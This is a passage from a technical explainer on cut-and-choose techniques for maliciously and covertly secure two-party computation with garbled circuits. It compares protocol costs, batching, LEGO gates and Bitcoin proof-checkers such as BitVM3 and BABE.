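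Lindell also counted the operations for AES, a standard cipher, with a circuit of 6,800 gates and 128-bit inputs. His protocol uses 3.7 million encryptions, compared with about 11 million for Lindell and Pinkas's, and sends 178 million bits instead of about 450 million. But it needs over a third more exponentiations, which are much slower than encryptions. The saving is therefore less than threefold for a circuit of this size, but it gets closer to threefold as circuits grow. In one earlier implementation that Lindell cites, garbling and running the circuits took 99.999% of the time on a large problem.

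### Why the deterrence factor is slightly lower

From δ = 2^(−s), one would expect a deterrence factor of 1 − 2^(−s). Lindell proves only

ε = 1 − 2^(−s+1),

because Alice can fail without Bob being able to accuse her. Suppose she makes a single bad circuit. Half the time he opens it and accuses her. The other half of the time he runs it. Unless he has opened all the good circuits, he still gets the correct result, and Alice gains nothing. But he has to keep quiet about any conflict, for the same reason as before.

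With eight circuits, and ignoring the small correction for the case in which Bob would open them all, the possible outcomes are:

| Bad circuits | Bob accuses Alice | Alice succeeds | Bob gets the correct result and stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128/256 | 1/256 | 127/256 |
| 4 | 240/256 | 1/256 | 15/256 |
| 8 | 255/256 | 1/256 | 0 |

Alice has the same chance of success in every row, so she can minimize her risk of an accusation by spoiling only one circuit. Adding circuits does not raise that risk above one half, but each one makes her cheating less likely to succeed.

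Lindell turns these outcomes into a deterrence factor using the ideal world from Aumann and Lindell's proof, where a request to cheat exposes Alice with probability ε. A single bad circuit leads to an accusation in only half the runs, so the simulator can hardly request to cheat in more than half the runs without exposing her too often. For her overall chance of success to be 2^(−s), each request must then succeed with probability 2 × 2^(−s), or 2^(−s+1), which is the value of 1 − ε.

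The adjustment costs one circuit. Lindell gives these numbers for a deterrence factor of 0.99, and 11 circuits for 0.999:

| Protocol | Deterrence factor (ε) | Circuits for the function | Small circuits for the second computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann and Lindell (one circuit run) | 0.99 | 100 | none |
| Lindell and Pinkas (majority) | 0.99 | 24 | none |
| Lindell | 0.99 | 8 | 24 |
| Lindell | 0.999 | 11 | about 33 |

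The figure of 24 for Lindell and Pinkas is slightly higher than the 22 their formula alone requires. The last entry assumes the same three-to-one ratio as the row above it. If the bidding function had a million gates, the 8 main circuits would contain 8 million gates, and the 24 small circuits, with 32-bit bids, would add only 768 gates.

The gap is narrower at lower deterrence factors. For a factor of 0.9, Lindell's protocol needs 5 circuits and Aumann and Lindell's needs 10. For 1/2, both need at least 2, but Lindell's also needs the second computation. The logarithmic law therefore helps mainly those who want much more than a moderate chance of catching a cheat.

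### Two other routes to the same law

*Efficient Secure Two-Party Computation Using Symmetric Cut-and-Choose* (Huang, Katz and Evans, 2013) gives another protocol that, like Lindell's, needs only one good circuit. Both parties garble s circuits, and each opens half of the other's and runs the rest. Bob accepts a value for an output bit only if at least one of Alice's circuits gives it when he runs them and at least one of his gives it when she runs them. If Bob is honest, all of his circuits are correct, so he never accepts a wrong value. He accepts the correct value as long as at least one of the circuits he runs is good.

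The hard part is comparing these results without revealing anything more. For each output wire, Alice chooses one secret for 0 and another for 1. She splits each secret into s shares, any s/2 + 1 of which are enough to recover it, and uses a different share as the output key in each of her s circuits. When she opens half of her circuits, Bob learns s/2 shares of every secret, one too few to recover it. Running a good circuit gives him the missing share of the secret for the correct value. Bob does the same in his circuits. The parties then use a secure equality test to check which secrets the other has recovered.

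Since each party opens a fixed half, Alice has to guess exactly which of her circuits Bob will run, so δ is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose half of s circuits. For δ = 2^-40, each party needs 44 circuits, or 88 in total. This is about twice as many as in Lindell's protocol, but the parties work at the same time, so Huang and colleagues expect their protocol to run up to three times faster than majority voting. Both parties can also learn the result without extra work.

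*Secure Two-Party Computation with Reusable Bit-Commitments* (Brandão, 2013) introduces the other route, called forge-and-lose. Here, too, a conflict between two results lets Bob recover Alice's input, but he can do it by himself, without a second computation. At the start, Alice encrypts her input so that anyone who can factor a certain large number can read it, and she proves that it is the same input she uses in the circuits. Each output bit corresponds to a square modulo that number. One square root stands for 0 and another for 1, and a circuit's result gives Bob one of these two roots.

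A small example shows how Bob can factor a number once he has both roots. Modulo 21, the numbers 2 and 5 have the same square, since 2² = 4 and 5² = 25, which leaves a remainder of 4. Their difference is 3 and their sum is 7, and these are the factors of 21. Bob can't feasibly factor a 3,072-bit number unless he has two such roots. If Alice forges a result that conflicts with a correct one, Bob gets both roots and can use them to learn her input.

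Brandão's protocol needs 41 circuits to limit a cheater's chance of success to 2^-40, and Bob runs at most 20 of them. Brandão calculates that majority voting would need at least 123. The commitments and proofs add about 55% to the traffic for the AES circuit, but only 8% for a circuit with 90,825 non-XOR gates. The protocol needs fewer exponentiations than the alternatives, but each one takes longer because the numbers are larger. Frederiksen, Jakobsen and Nielsen (2014), in *Faster Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation Using the GPU*, later designed a version of forge-and-lose that avoids the second computation and doesn't assume that problems such as factoring are hard.

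### Limiting what an undetected cheat can gain

All of these protocols make undetected cheating rarer, and Mohassel and Riva's *Garbled Circuits Checking Garbled Circuits* (2013) also limits the harm it can do. The usual definition of covert security gives Bob no protection once a cheat goes undetected. Under Mohassel and Riva's definition, he never accepts a wrong result, and an undetected cheat reveals at most one bit of information about his input. Their ε is the probability of undetected cheating, written δ here.

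The starting point is a protocol by Mohassel and Franklin that uses only two circuits. Alice garbles one and Bob runs it, and Bob garbles the other and Alice runs it. They then compare the results with a secure equality test and accept only if the two match. Since an honest party's circuit is correct, a wrong result can't pass. But a cheating Alice can build a circuit that gives the correct result only if Bob's bid is above a certain figure. She then learns whether it is by seeing whether Bob stops, and she can do this in every run.

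If each party garbles t circuits and opens all but one of the other's, a bad circuit gets through with probability 1/t. Mohassel and Riva point out that Alice can cheat even if all the circuits are correct, by entering one bid in the circuit she garbled and a different bid in Bob's. She learns something about his bid from whether the two results agree, and inspecting the circuits would not reveal what she did.

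They close this gap with small additional circuits that mask each party's input with random bits, once in the circuits that party garbled and once in those it received. The other party checks that the two masked versions match. Random masks also hide the result until the checks are complete, so a cheater who is caught does not learn it.

In the simpler of the two constructions, each party supplies 1/δ circuits. With ten circuits each, Alice has a one-in-ten chance of learning one bit. Getting that chance below 2^-10 would require about a thousand circuits from each party. In the other construction, the number of circuits grows only with log(1/δ), and the total work is roughly the same as running a covert protocol in both directions.

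How much this protects Bob depends on his input, because Alice may choose the bit she learns, and it can answer any yes-or-no question about the two inputs. If Bob's input is a large database, one bit is a small loss. If it is a bid, the answer to "Is it above ten million?" may be all she wanted to know. The protocol guarantees correct results at any δ, so the limit on harm is most valuable when the parties have the resources for only a few circuits.

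## When an opened copy is cheaper than a used one

The number of circuits is a poor guide to how much data a protocol sends. Bob needs every gate of a circuit he runs, but to check a circuit he only needs to know how Alice made it. She can generate all the random-looking keys for a circuit from a short random string, the seed. Anyone with the seed can then rebuild the garbled circuit exactly.

### Sending a seed instead of a circuit

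In 2008, Goyal, Mohassel and Smith, in *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries*, used this fact to cut the traffic in Aumann and Lindell's protocol. Their version checks the circuits as follows:

1. Alice picks t seeds and garbles one circuit from each. She sends Bob only a fingerprint of each circuit.
2. Bob tells her which circuit he will keep.
3. Alice sends him the seeds of all the others. He garbles those circuits himself and compares their fingerprints with the ones he already has.
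4. Alice sends the remaining circuit in full, and Bob runs it.

The fingerprints commit Alice to her circuits. She has to send the last circuit in full and keep its seed secret, because Bob could use the seed to work out both keys for each of her input wires and read her bid.

The oblivious transfers also get smaller. Aumann and Lindell run them first because their proof needs Bob to commit to his input before he receives the circuits. Goyal and colleagues noticed that he doesn't need his keys that early, so their protocol starts the transfers, pauses once Bob can no longer change his bits, and finishes after he has chosen a circuit. Each transfer then delivers keys for one circuit instead of t.

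In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, traffic grows in proportion to t(|C| + sm), where |C| is the number of gates, m is the length of Bob's input and s is the number of shares per bit. In the new protocol, it grows in proportion to |C| + sm + t. Modern garbling takes 32 bytes per AND gate, so a copy of a bidding circuit with a million AND gates takes 32 MB. Each additional copy adds only three fingerprints and two seeds, or about 128 bytes, because Alice also hashes her commitments to the input keys. Going from ten copies to 100 raises the deterrence factor from 0.9 to 0.99 and adds less than 12 kB of traffic. Sending the 90 extra circuits in full would add almost 2.9 GB.

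(Readers of the paper should note that its formal definition swaps ε and 1 − ε: the trusted party there exposes a cheater with probability 1 − ε, although the text defines ε as the probability of detection.)

The amount of computation does not fall, because Alice still garbles t circuits and Bob now garbles t − 1 of them again. For a deterrence factor of 0.99, Alice garbles 100 circuits and Bob garbles 99, a total of 199 garblings, compared with one in a protocol with no checks.

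Goyal and colleagues also applied the idea to protocols that take a majority vote. Because opened circuits add almost no traffic, the parties can prepare more circuits and open a larger share of them. For the same chance of undetected cheating, they estimate that this cuts the traffic of one of Mohassel and Franklin's protocols by a factor of about 12 for a 256-gate circuit that compares two 32-bit numbers. For a 4,383-gate circuit that finds the median of two sorted lists, the factor is at least 30.

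### How much more a used copy costs

The best number of circuit copies to open depends on the cost ratio r, the cost of a used copy divided by the cost of an opened one. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2016) calculated r for several functions in *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols*. For an opened copy, Alice sends a 256-bit fingerprint and a 128-bit seed. The AES circuit has 6,800 AND gates of 256 bits each, so a used copy takes about 4,533 times as much traffic. For sorting a million 32-bit numbers, r is about 4.2 billion.

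Measured in time, r is far smaller, because both parties still have to garble the opened copies. Zhu and colleagues timed a circuit with 31 million AND gates on two rented Amazon servers:

| Connection | Seconds to check a copy | Seconds to send and run a copy | Cost ratio (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 13.9 | 24.1 | 1.37 |
| 100 Mbps | 13.9 | 103.5 | 4.22 |
| 10 Mbps | 13.9 | 818 | 29.9 |

The ratio is lower than the second time divided by the first because Alice garbles every circuit twice, once for the fingerprint and again after Bob has chosen. This way she doesn't have to store circuits that may be very large. On the fastest connection, r is (13.9 + 24.1)/(13.9 + 13.9), or 1.37. On the slowest, sending the circuit's 992 MB takes about 794 of the 818 seconds.

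The same protocol can have a ratio r in the millions for someone who pays for network traffic, and close to 1 for someone with a fast network but too few processors. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring r on the machines that will run the protocol before choosing the number of copies.

### A game over how many circuits to run

In Lindell's protocol, Bob needs only one good circuit among those he runs. He tosses a coin for each of 40 circuits to decide whether to open it or run it, so he runs about 20. If a circuit he runs takes 100 times the resources of one he opens, those 20 account for 99% of the total. He could reduce the total by asking for more circuits and running fewer.

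Zhu and colleagues treat the choice as a game. The number of circuits, n, is public. Alice decides how many of them to spoil, b. Bob decides how many to run, e, and picks a random set of that size, but he tells her nothing until she has committed to all n. If opening a circuit costs one unit, the total cost is (n − e) + r·e. Averaged over Bob's random choice of e, this comes to

n + (r − 1)·E[e],

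where E[e] is the average number of circuits he runs.

Alice wins only if Bob runs exactly the circuits she spoiled. For that, he must first happen to run b circuits, which he does with probability x_b. He must then pick her b circuits out of the C(n,b) possible sets of that size. Whatever b she chooses, her chance must not exceed the limit, so

x_b / C(n,b) ≤ δ.

(Zhu and colleagues write ε for this limit.) Multiplying both sides by C(n,b) caps the probability that Bob runs b circuits at δ·C(n,b). Since he wants to run as few as possible, he assigns the maximum probability to the smallest number first, then to the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. This greedy method gives the least resource-intensive strategy for a given n. A computer can repeat it for every plausible n within seconds and keep the best result.

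This example uses δ = 1/100 and r = 10, and ignores the option of opening everything. With 13 circuits, there are 13 ways to pick one and 78 ways to pick two, so Bob can run one circuit in 13% of cases, two in 78%, and three in the remaining 9%. He runs 1.96 circuits on average, at a total cost of 13 + 9 × 1.96, or about 30.6 units. If he always ran two, he would need 15 circuits, because 14 give only 91 pairs, and the cost would be 33 units. Tossing a coin for each of seven circuits would cost about 39 units.

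Running a random number of circuits works better because Alice has to guess how many to spoil, as with Lindell's coin tosses. If Bob always ran two, spoiling one or three would be pointless, so he would have more protection against those attacks than he needs. By occasionally running one or three, he gives up some of that excess.

When r = 1, opened and used copies cost the same, so the total cost is n and Bob wants as few circuits as possible. For δ = 2^-40, the caps add up to 1 at exactly 40 circuits, so every probability must equal its cap. Lindell's coin tosses give these same probabilities, so his method has the lowest cost in this special case.

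The next table compares three strategies for δ = 2^-40. Costs are in units of one opened copy.

| r | Strategy | Circuits (n) | Circuits Bob runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Coin tosses | 40 | 20 on average | 220 |
| 10 | Best fixed number | 67 | 11 | 166 |
| 10 | Zhu and colleagues | 65 | 11 in 80% of runs, otherwise mostly 10 | 162 |
| 100 | Coin tosses | 40 | 20 on average | 2,020 |
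| 100 | Best fixed number | 181 | 7 | 874 |
| 100 | Zhu and colleagues | 180 | 7 in 96% of runs, otherwise mostly 6 | 869 |

Zhu and colleagues' strategies save 26.4% at r = 10 and 57.0% at r = 100 compared with coin tosses. Almost all of the saving comes from running fewer circuits. Randomizing how many are run lowers the cost by only 2.5% at r = 10 and 0.6% at r = 100, so a designer who finds a fixed number easier to implement loses little.

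As r grows, the cheapest choice is to run fewer circuits, but each one Bob cuts requires a larger increase in the total. If the number he runs is fixed, running seven of 181 circuits is cheapest when r is between 58 and 127, five of 669 when r is between 363 and 1,600, and three of 18,756 when r is between about 16,500 and 1.5 million. For the AES circuit, which has a traffic ratio of 4,533, running four of 2,268 is cheapest. Zhu and colleagues report a tenfold saving in traffic for r around 70 million, which corresponds to comparing two 1,000-character strings by the number of edits between them. At that ratio, Bob runs two circuits instead of 20. Running just one would take a total of 1.1 trillion circuits, so the saving stays near tenfold until r is in the trillions.

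Majority voting also benefits. At r = 100, the best strategy is to prepare 514 circuits and usually run 13, which saves 65.3% compared with the best earlier choice. At r = 10, it is to prepare 361 and usually run 23, which saves 13.5%. Bob should always run an odd number. With four circuits, for example, Alice needs two bad ones to deny him a majority, the same as with three.

The savings in time are smaller. For protocols that need one good circuit, Zhu and colleagues calculate no speedup on the gigabit connection, 13% at 100 Mbps and 76% at 10 Mbps. For majority voting, the figures are 12%, 26% and 106%. Protocols in which Alice would normally send all the circuits in her first message also need extra rounds, so that she can commit first and send the used copies later.

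Running fewer circuits also helps Bob deter Alice. With coin tosses, he opens a single bad circuit only half the time. If he runs seven of 181 circuits and opens the rest, he opens the bad one with probability 174/181, or 96%.

### Proof-checkers for Bitcoin

The largest garbled circuits that people now check in this way come from work on Bitcoin. Bitcoin owners sometimes want to lock up coins until something happens elsewhere, such as the repayment of a loan on another blockchain. They can prove such an event with a SNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly. An ordinary computer checks the proof easily, but Bitcoin's scripting language is so limited that the check would fill about 900 MB of block space, or 225 blocks, according to *BABE* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, 2026).

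Garbled circuits move the check off the blockchain. Suppose Alice will later want to withdraw locked coins, and Bob wants to stop her if she has no right to them. In a protocol called BitVM3, Alice prepares a garbled circuit that checks her proof and outputs a secret only if the proof is invalid. She gives it to Bob before anyone locks up coins. To withdraw, she posts her proof on Bitcoin with a special signature, whose pieces are also the circuit's input keys. If the proof is invalid, Bob runs the circuit, obtains the secret and posts it, which blocks the withdrawal. The garbling only has to keep Bob from extracting the secret when Alice's proof is valid. It doesn't need to hide the proof, which is public.

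This is much cheaper on the blockchain than the previous method, BitVM2, in which the parties post intermediate results of the check. Garg and colleagues put the cost of a dispute at about $14,000 with BitVM2 and less than $40 with BitVM3. In *BitVM3*, Woll, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) put it at up to $16,000 with BitVM2 and about $9 with their method, and they expect the lower cost to allow smaller bonds.

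The garbled circuit, however, is 42 GiB. It has about ten billion gates, of which about three billion take up space. (Garg and colleagues also use a count of 2.7 billion gates of 16 bytes each, which gives just over 40 GiB.) Garbling it takes about six minutes on one processor core. Alice could cheat by preparing a circuit that never outputs the secret, so Bob has to check it. Garg and colleagues consider a zero-knowledge proof of its correctness infeasible, which leaves cut-and-choose as the way to check it.

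Alice garbles N circuits, and Bob opens all but M of them. Any good circuit among the M will give him the secret, so Alice succeeds only if he keeps exactly the M circuits that she spoiled:

δ = 1/C(N,M).

This is the game Zhu and colleagues analyzed, played with a fixed number of used copies. Bob already knows Alice's input, so he doesn't need the second computation that Lindell's protocol uses to recover it.

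For BitVM3, Garg and colleagues mainly use N = 181 and M = 7. The number of ways to choose seven circuits from 181 is

C(181,7) = (181 × 180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176 × 175)/(7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1,122,839,183,400.

This is slightly more than 2^40 (1,099,511,627,776), so Alice's chance is just below 2^-40. With 180 circuits there would be only 1,079,414,463,600 ways, which is too few.

Bob needs only the seven used copies in full. They take up 294 GiB, whereas all 181 would take 7.4 TiB. If only traffic mattered, he should keep even fewer. A circuit of this size is about 900 million times as large as a seed and a fingerprint together, and at that ratio, keeping two out of roughly 1.5 million minimizes traffic. But at six minutes each, garbling 1.5 million circuits would take one core about 17 years. Garg and colleagues chose 181 circuits because garbling them takes a tolerable time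 and the cost on the blockchain stays acceptable.

Their protocol, BABE, makes this choice easier by shrinking the circuit. It handles most of the proof check with a different kind of encryption and leaves only one multiplication on an elliptic curve to the garbled circuit. The data for each copy shrinks to 22 MiB, and setting up one copy takes about 0.17 seconds. BABE also reverses the roles, so that Bob does the garbling and Alice checks and runs the circuits. Garg and colleagues compare the two protocols on the same processor, with δ at most 2^-40 in every row:

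| Copies (N) | Used (M) | BitVM3, garbling | BitVM3, whole setup | BABE, whole setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 10 | 44 min | 1 h 29 min | 6 s |
| 95 | 9 | 54 min | 1 h 48 min | 6 s |
| 124 | 8 | 1 h 10 min | 2 h 19 min | 7 s |
| 181 | 7 | 1 h 42 min | 3 h 24 min | 9 s |
| 307 | 6 | 2 h 52 min | 5 h 43 min | 14 s |
| 669 | 5 | 6 h 12 min | 12 h 23 min | 28 s |
| 2,268 | 4 | 20 h 31 min | 41 h 2 min | 1 min 37 s |
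| 18,756 | 3 | – | – | 12 min 31 s |

Garg and colleagues estimated the BitVM3 setup times by doubling the garbling time, because the other party has to garble the opened copies again. No figure in the table includes network transfer time, which matters much more for a 42 GiB circuit than for a 22 MiB one.

The open-source code for the BitVM3 circuit has become faster. An early version, BitVM's *Garbled SNARK Verifier Circuit*, garbles 11,174,708,821 gates in about 5 minutes and 50 seconds on a developer's laptop. Its demonstration prepares 16 copies on eight cores in just under 12 minutes and keeps one, which leaves a cheater one chance in 16. BitVM's later *Garbled SNARK Verifier* takes about 3 minutes and 20 seconds per copy. Both process the circuit as a stream, so garbling a copy takes less than 200 MB of memory even though the garbled copy is over 200 times as large.

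The early version's rule for estimating the total time is to divide the number of copies by the number of cores, round up, and multiply by the time per copy. For 181 copies on eight cores, that gives 23 batches, which take about 2 hours and 14 minutes at the earlier speed and 1 hour and 17 minutes at the later one.

### One set of keys for all the used copies

Bitcoin adds a cost that other uses of garbled circuits don't have. Each used copy has its own input keys, and the party who garbled the copies has to post those keys on the blockchain and pay for every byte. With seven used copies, Alice would pay for seven sets of keys. This is a reason to use few copies even when the circuits are small. For BABE, Garg and colleagues focus on four used copies, although that requires 2,268 copies in total.

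One remedy, soldering, is to post the keys for a single copy and tell Bob in advance how the keys for the others differ from them. A zero-knowledge proof shows him that the differences are correct. For BABE with four used copies, generating the proof adds about 12 minutes to a setup that otherwise takes 97 seconds. For BitVM3 with seven, it adds 33 minutes to a setup that otherwise takes almost three and a half hours.

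In *Glock*, Eagen (2025) proposed doing this with secret sharing, which needs no such proof. *Efficient verifiable cut and choose for Glock*, a design note, explains the steps. For each input wire, Alice picks one polynomial for the value 0 and another for the value 1. Each has degree k, where k is the number of copies that Bob will open, and the key for copy i comes from the polynomial's value at i. Determining a polynomial of degree k takes k + 1 points, and the opened copies give Bob only k. Once he learns the key for one used copy, he can calculate the keys for all the others.

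Suppose there are four copies, of which Bob opens two, and Alice's polynomial for one of the keys is

f(x) = 2x² + 3x + 5.

The four keys are then f(1) = 10, f(2) = 19, f(3) = 32 and f(4) = 49. If Bob opens copies 1 and 2, he learns 10 and 19, but infinitely many parabolas pass through those two points. When Alice posts 32 for copy 3, only one parabola fits all three points, and Bob can use it to compute copy 4's key, 49. In practice the arithmetic is modulo a very large prime, and with 181 copies and seven used, the polynomials have degree 174.

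Bob has to know that the unopened keys lie on the polynomial, so Alice commits to its coefficients in a form that lets him calculate a commitment to its value for any copy without learning the value. He compares these commitments with her commitments to the keys and stops if any differ.

Bob also has to be sure of getting the missing point when Alice withdraws, so they use adaptor signatures. Bob gives Alice two unfinished signatures for each input wire, one for each value of the bit. She can finish a signature only by adding the secret number behind the matching key, and her withdrawal needs one finished signature per wire. Once the withdrawal appears on the blockchain, Bob subtracts each unfinished signature from the finished one to get the secret number. He learns nothing about the keys for the opposite bits. If he learned those keys, he could run the circuits on an invalid proof that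 Alice never posted and block an honest withdrawal.

The secret Bob wants needs similar protection. If every circuit contained the same secret, he would learn it from the first one he opened. So Alice uses another polynomial of degree k for the output keys, whose value at 0 is the secret. The opened copies again leave Bob one point short, and he gets that point by running any good copy on an invalid proof. Huang, Katz and Evans split output keys into shares in much the same way in 2013.

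The design note also suggests treating eight input bits as one wire with 256 possible values. Alice then posts one signature per byte instead of eight, but she must prepare 256 polynomials for each byte instead of 16. As with the extra opened copies, she does more work on her own computer to save space on the blockchain.

Khambhati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a full protocol in *Mosaic*, with working code for a proof-checker of the kind used in BitVM3. The space the protocol takes on the blockchain doesn't depend on the number of copies. Alpen Labs, where most of the team works, released the code in May 2026 and plans to use it in its own network for financial applications (*Introducing Mosaic*, 2026). The circuits may shrink further, since Alpen Labs' *Shrinking Glock* (2026) presents a technique that makes garbled circuits like those in BABE 20 to 45 times smaller.

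Garg and colleagues tested the polynomial method with BABE's parameters, in a draft prototype that doesn't yet include the Bitcoin transactions. With six used copies out of 307, the method adds 159 seconds, compared with 969 for soldering. With five out of 669, it adds 333 seconds, compared with 866 for soldering. Soldering time increases with the number of used copies, while the polynomial method's time increases with the total number of copies.

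This changes how many copies it is best to prepare and use. When each used copy required its own keys on the blockchain, it made sense to prepare 2,268 copies so that only four had to be used. With polynomials, ten used copies take no more block space than four, and 78 copies in total are enough. Garg and colleagues estimate that the whole setup for BABE would then take about 40 seconds. The ten used copies would take up about 222 MiB, which is easy to store, but ten BitVM3 circuits would take up 420 GiB.

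## Sharing the checks across many runs, and doing without copies

A single run needs 40 circuits for δ = 2^-40, but two parties who compute the same function many times need far fewer per run. Suppose Alice and Bob bid against each other for a thousand licences. They can prepare the circuits for all the auctions together, so every circuit Bob opens counts as a check on every auction. Lindell and Riva (2014), in *Cut-and-Choose Yao-Based Secure Computation in the Online/Offline and Batch Settings*, worked out how much this saves. Huang, Katz and colleagues had the same idea independently in *Amortizing Garbled Circuits*.

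### Sorting circuits into buckets

For N runs, the method works as follows:

1. Alice garbles T circuits and commits to them.
2. Bob opens a random selection and stops if he finds a bad one.
3. He shuffles the unopened circuits into N buckets of B circuits each.
4. For each run, he takes one bucket and runs all the circuits in it.

Lindell and Riva build on Lindell's 2013 protocol, so one good circuit per bucket is enough to give Bob the correct result. Alice can cheat only if some bucket contains nothing but bad circuits, and she has to finalize all T circuits before Bob shuffles them.

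Take eight circuits for three runs. Bob opens two and sorts the other six into three buckets of two. If Alice spoils two circuits, both have to escape the check and then land in the same bucket. There are 28 pairs Bob could open, and 15 of them avoid both bad circuits. The first bad circuit is equally likely to share its bucket with any of the five others, so the two end up together one time in five. Her chance of success is 15/28 × 1/5, or 3/28. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

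| Bad circuits | Bob opens none of them | Some bucket is then all bad | Alice succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15/28 | 1/5 | 3/28 |
| 3 | 10/28 | 3/5 | 6/28 |
| 4 | 6/28 | 1 | 6/28 |
| 5 | 3/28 | 1 | 3/28 |
| 6 | 1/28 | 1 | 1/28 |

Alice does best with three or four bad circuits, which give her a 21% chance. This is poor protection, but it improves quickly as the batch grows. With 800 circuits for 300 runs, and Bob opening 200 of the circuits, her best chance is 0.46%, although the number of circuits per run is the same. Two bad circuits that escape the check now have only a 1 in 599 chance of ending up in the same run. To make that likely, she would have to spoil so many circuits that Bob would almost certainly open a bad one.

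For k bad circuits, Lindell and Riva limit her chance to

[C(T − k, NB − k) / C(T, NB)] × N × C(k, B) / C(NB, B).

The part in square brackets is the probability that Bob opens none of the bad circuits. The rest is the average number of all-bad buckets, which overstates the risk slightly when there could be more than one. With this formula and a simpler one derived from it, they find these settings for δ = 2^-40:

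| Runs (N) | Circuits per bucket (B) | Share opened | Circuits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 10 | 11 | 45% | 20 |
| 32 | 10 | 20% | 12.5 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 15% | 7.06 |
| 1,048,576 | 4 | 2% | 4.08 |
| about 1 billion | 3 | 1% | 3.03 |

For a batch of 1,024 runs, Alice garbles 7,229 circuits instead of 40,960, and the chance that at least one run in the batch goes wrong is at most 2^-40, which is less than one in a trillion.

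Each run needs at least two circuits. If each bucket held a single circuit, Alice would only need to get one bad circuit past the check, and the parties would again need 1/δ circuits per run.

In the largest batches, Bob relies much more on the shuffle than on the check. With a million runs he opens only 2% of the circuits, so if Alice spoils one, the check has a 98% chance of missing it. She still gains nothing, because the bad circuit shares a bucket with three good ones.

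Bob can also reduce the work done during each run by opening more circuits beforehand. With 1,024 runs, opening 90% of the circuits reduces the buckets from six circuits to four, but raises the total number of circuits from about 7 to 40 per run. Opening 35% gives buckets of five at 7.69 circuits per run, which looks like a better choice unless using a copy in a run takes a lot of work.

### Adapting the protocol to a batch

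In Lindell's single-run protocol, all circuits share the same output keys, and a Bob who holds both keys for an output wire can recover Alice's input. In a batch, he would collect both keys without any cheating, because different auctions have different results. Lindell and Riva therefore give every circuit its own output keys. Once the buckets are fixed, Alice picks a secret string D for each bucket and a random string R for each of its output wires. She encrypts R under the keys that stand for 0 and the XOR of R and D under the keys that stand for 1. (XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.) Two conflicting results in the same bucket give Bob both R and the XOR of R and D, which together reveal D. He can then use D to get her input in the second, smaller computation. Conflicting results from different buckets don't reveal D, because each bucket has its own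 strings.

The small circuits for that second computation also go into buckets. Each of these buckets needs a majority of good circuits, so the savings are smaller. A batch of 1,024 runs takes 24 circuits per run, compared with about 125 for a single run.

Alice and Bob can do most of this before they know their bids. They add XOR gates to the circuit so that it takes each bid in two parts. Bob fixes a random first part, say 0011, during the preparation. When he later decides to bid 1001, he announces 1010, the XOR of 0011 and 1001. The announcement reveals nothing about his bid, because only he knows the first part.

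### Buckets of gates

Nielsen and Orlandi had already applied the bucket idea to individual gates in *LEGO for Two-Party Secure Computation* (2009). Alice garbles a large supply of gates. Bob checks some of them and shuffles the rest into buckets, each of which acts as one gate. A circuit with a million gates therefore counts as a batch of a million, even if the parties run it only once. By the figures above, it would need about four copies of each gate instead of 40 copies of the whole circuit.

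The gates have to be connected after Bob has shuffled them, and LEGO calls this soldering. It works in modern garbling because the two keys for any wire differ by the same secret string, Δ. Alice tells Bob the XOR of the 0 key on one wire and the 0 key on the next. He XORs this with the key he holds and gets the matching key for the next wire, without learning which bit it stands for. Alice has to prove that each of these differences is correct, and every gate in every bucket needs several.

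Soldering offsets much of the gain. In tests by Wang, Ranellucci and Katz (*Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation*, 2017), the best LEGO implementation took 104 milliseconds for the AES cipher, compared with 42 for cut-and-choose on whole circuits. But once the inputs were known, LEGO needed only 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 14 for whole circuits.

### When a check can miss a fault

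In LEGO, unlike the earlier schemes, Bob may not recognize a bad gate when he checks it, because he can't open it completely. Doing so would show him both keys for a wire, from which he could calculate Δ and then every other key in the circuit. Early versions of LEGO that use a common Δ therefore let him test only one of a gate's four input combinations. If Alice has corrupted a single row, he notices with probability τ = 1/4. (Wang and colleagues use τ for the number of runs.) Later designs raise τ to 1/2 with a garbling method that has two rows per gate, or to 1 by giving each gate its own Δ, which makes soldering more work.

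A lower τ lets Alice spoil more gates. In the example with eight copies and three buckets, her best chance changes as follows:

| Detection rate (τ) | Best number of bad copies | Alice succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 or 4 | 21% |
| 1/2 | 5 | 43% |
| 1/4 | 6 | 66% |

An unreliable check matters less in larger batches. With 800 gates and 300 buckets, halving τ from 1 to 1/2 raises her best chance from 0.46% to about 1.6%. If Bob puts three gates in each bucket and still checks a quarter of the total, her best chance falls to about 0.01%. He can therefore make up for an unreliable check with one extra gate per bucket, which adds little work if there are many buckets.

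It matters more when Bob runs only one of t copies. If Alice spoils k of them, he must happen to keep a bad one and miss the fault in all the others, so she succeeds with probability

(k/t) × (1 − τ)^(k−1).

With τ = 1/4, she does best by spoiling three or four copies, which raises her chance from 1/t to about 1.7/t. Bob can compensate by asking for 70% more copies, but τ still limits how much the check deters her. If she spoils one copy, he catches her with probability τ(1 − 1/t), which stays below 1/4 however many copies he opens.

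### Authenticated garbling

Wang and colleagues avoid copying the circuit. Alice and Bob build one garbled circuit together, in a way that prevents Alice from changing its logic without Bob noticing.

In an ordinary garbled circuit, Alice picks a secret mask bit for each wire, which has the same effect as shuffling the rows of a gate. Bob sees only the masked value, which is the true bit if the mask is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1. Alice can cheat by corrupting one row of an AND gate, say the one for masked inputs 0 and 0. If Bob stops, she knows he reached that row, and she can use the masks to work out the true bits on both input wires.

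The first change hides the masks from Alice. Each mask becomes the XOR of two random bits, one known only to Alice and one known only to Bob. The table for each gate also consists of two shares, which Bob combines when he runs the circuit. If Alice corrupts a row, Bob may still stop, but his stopping no longer tells her anything about his input.

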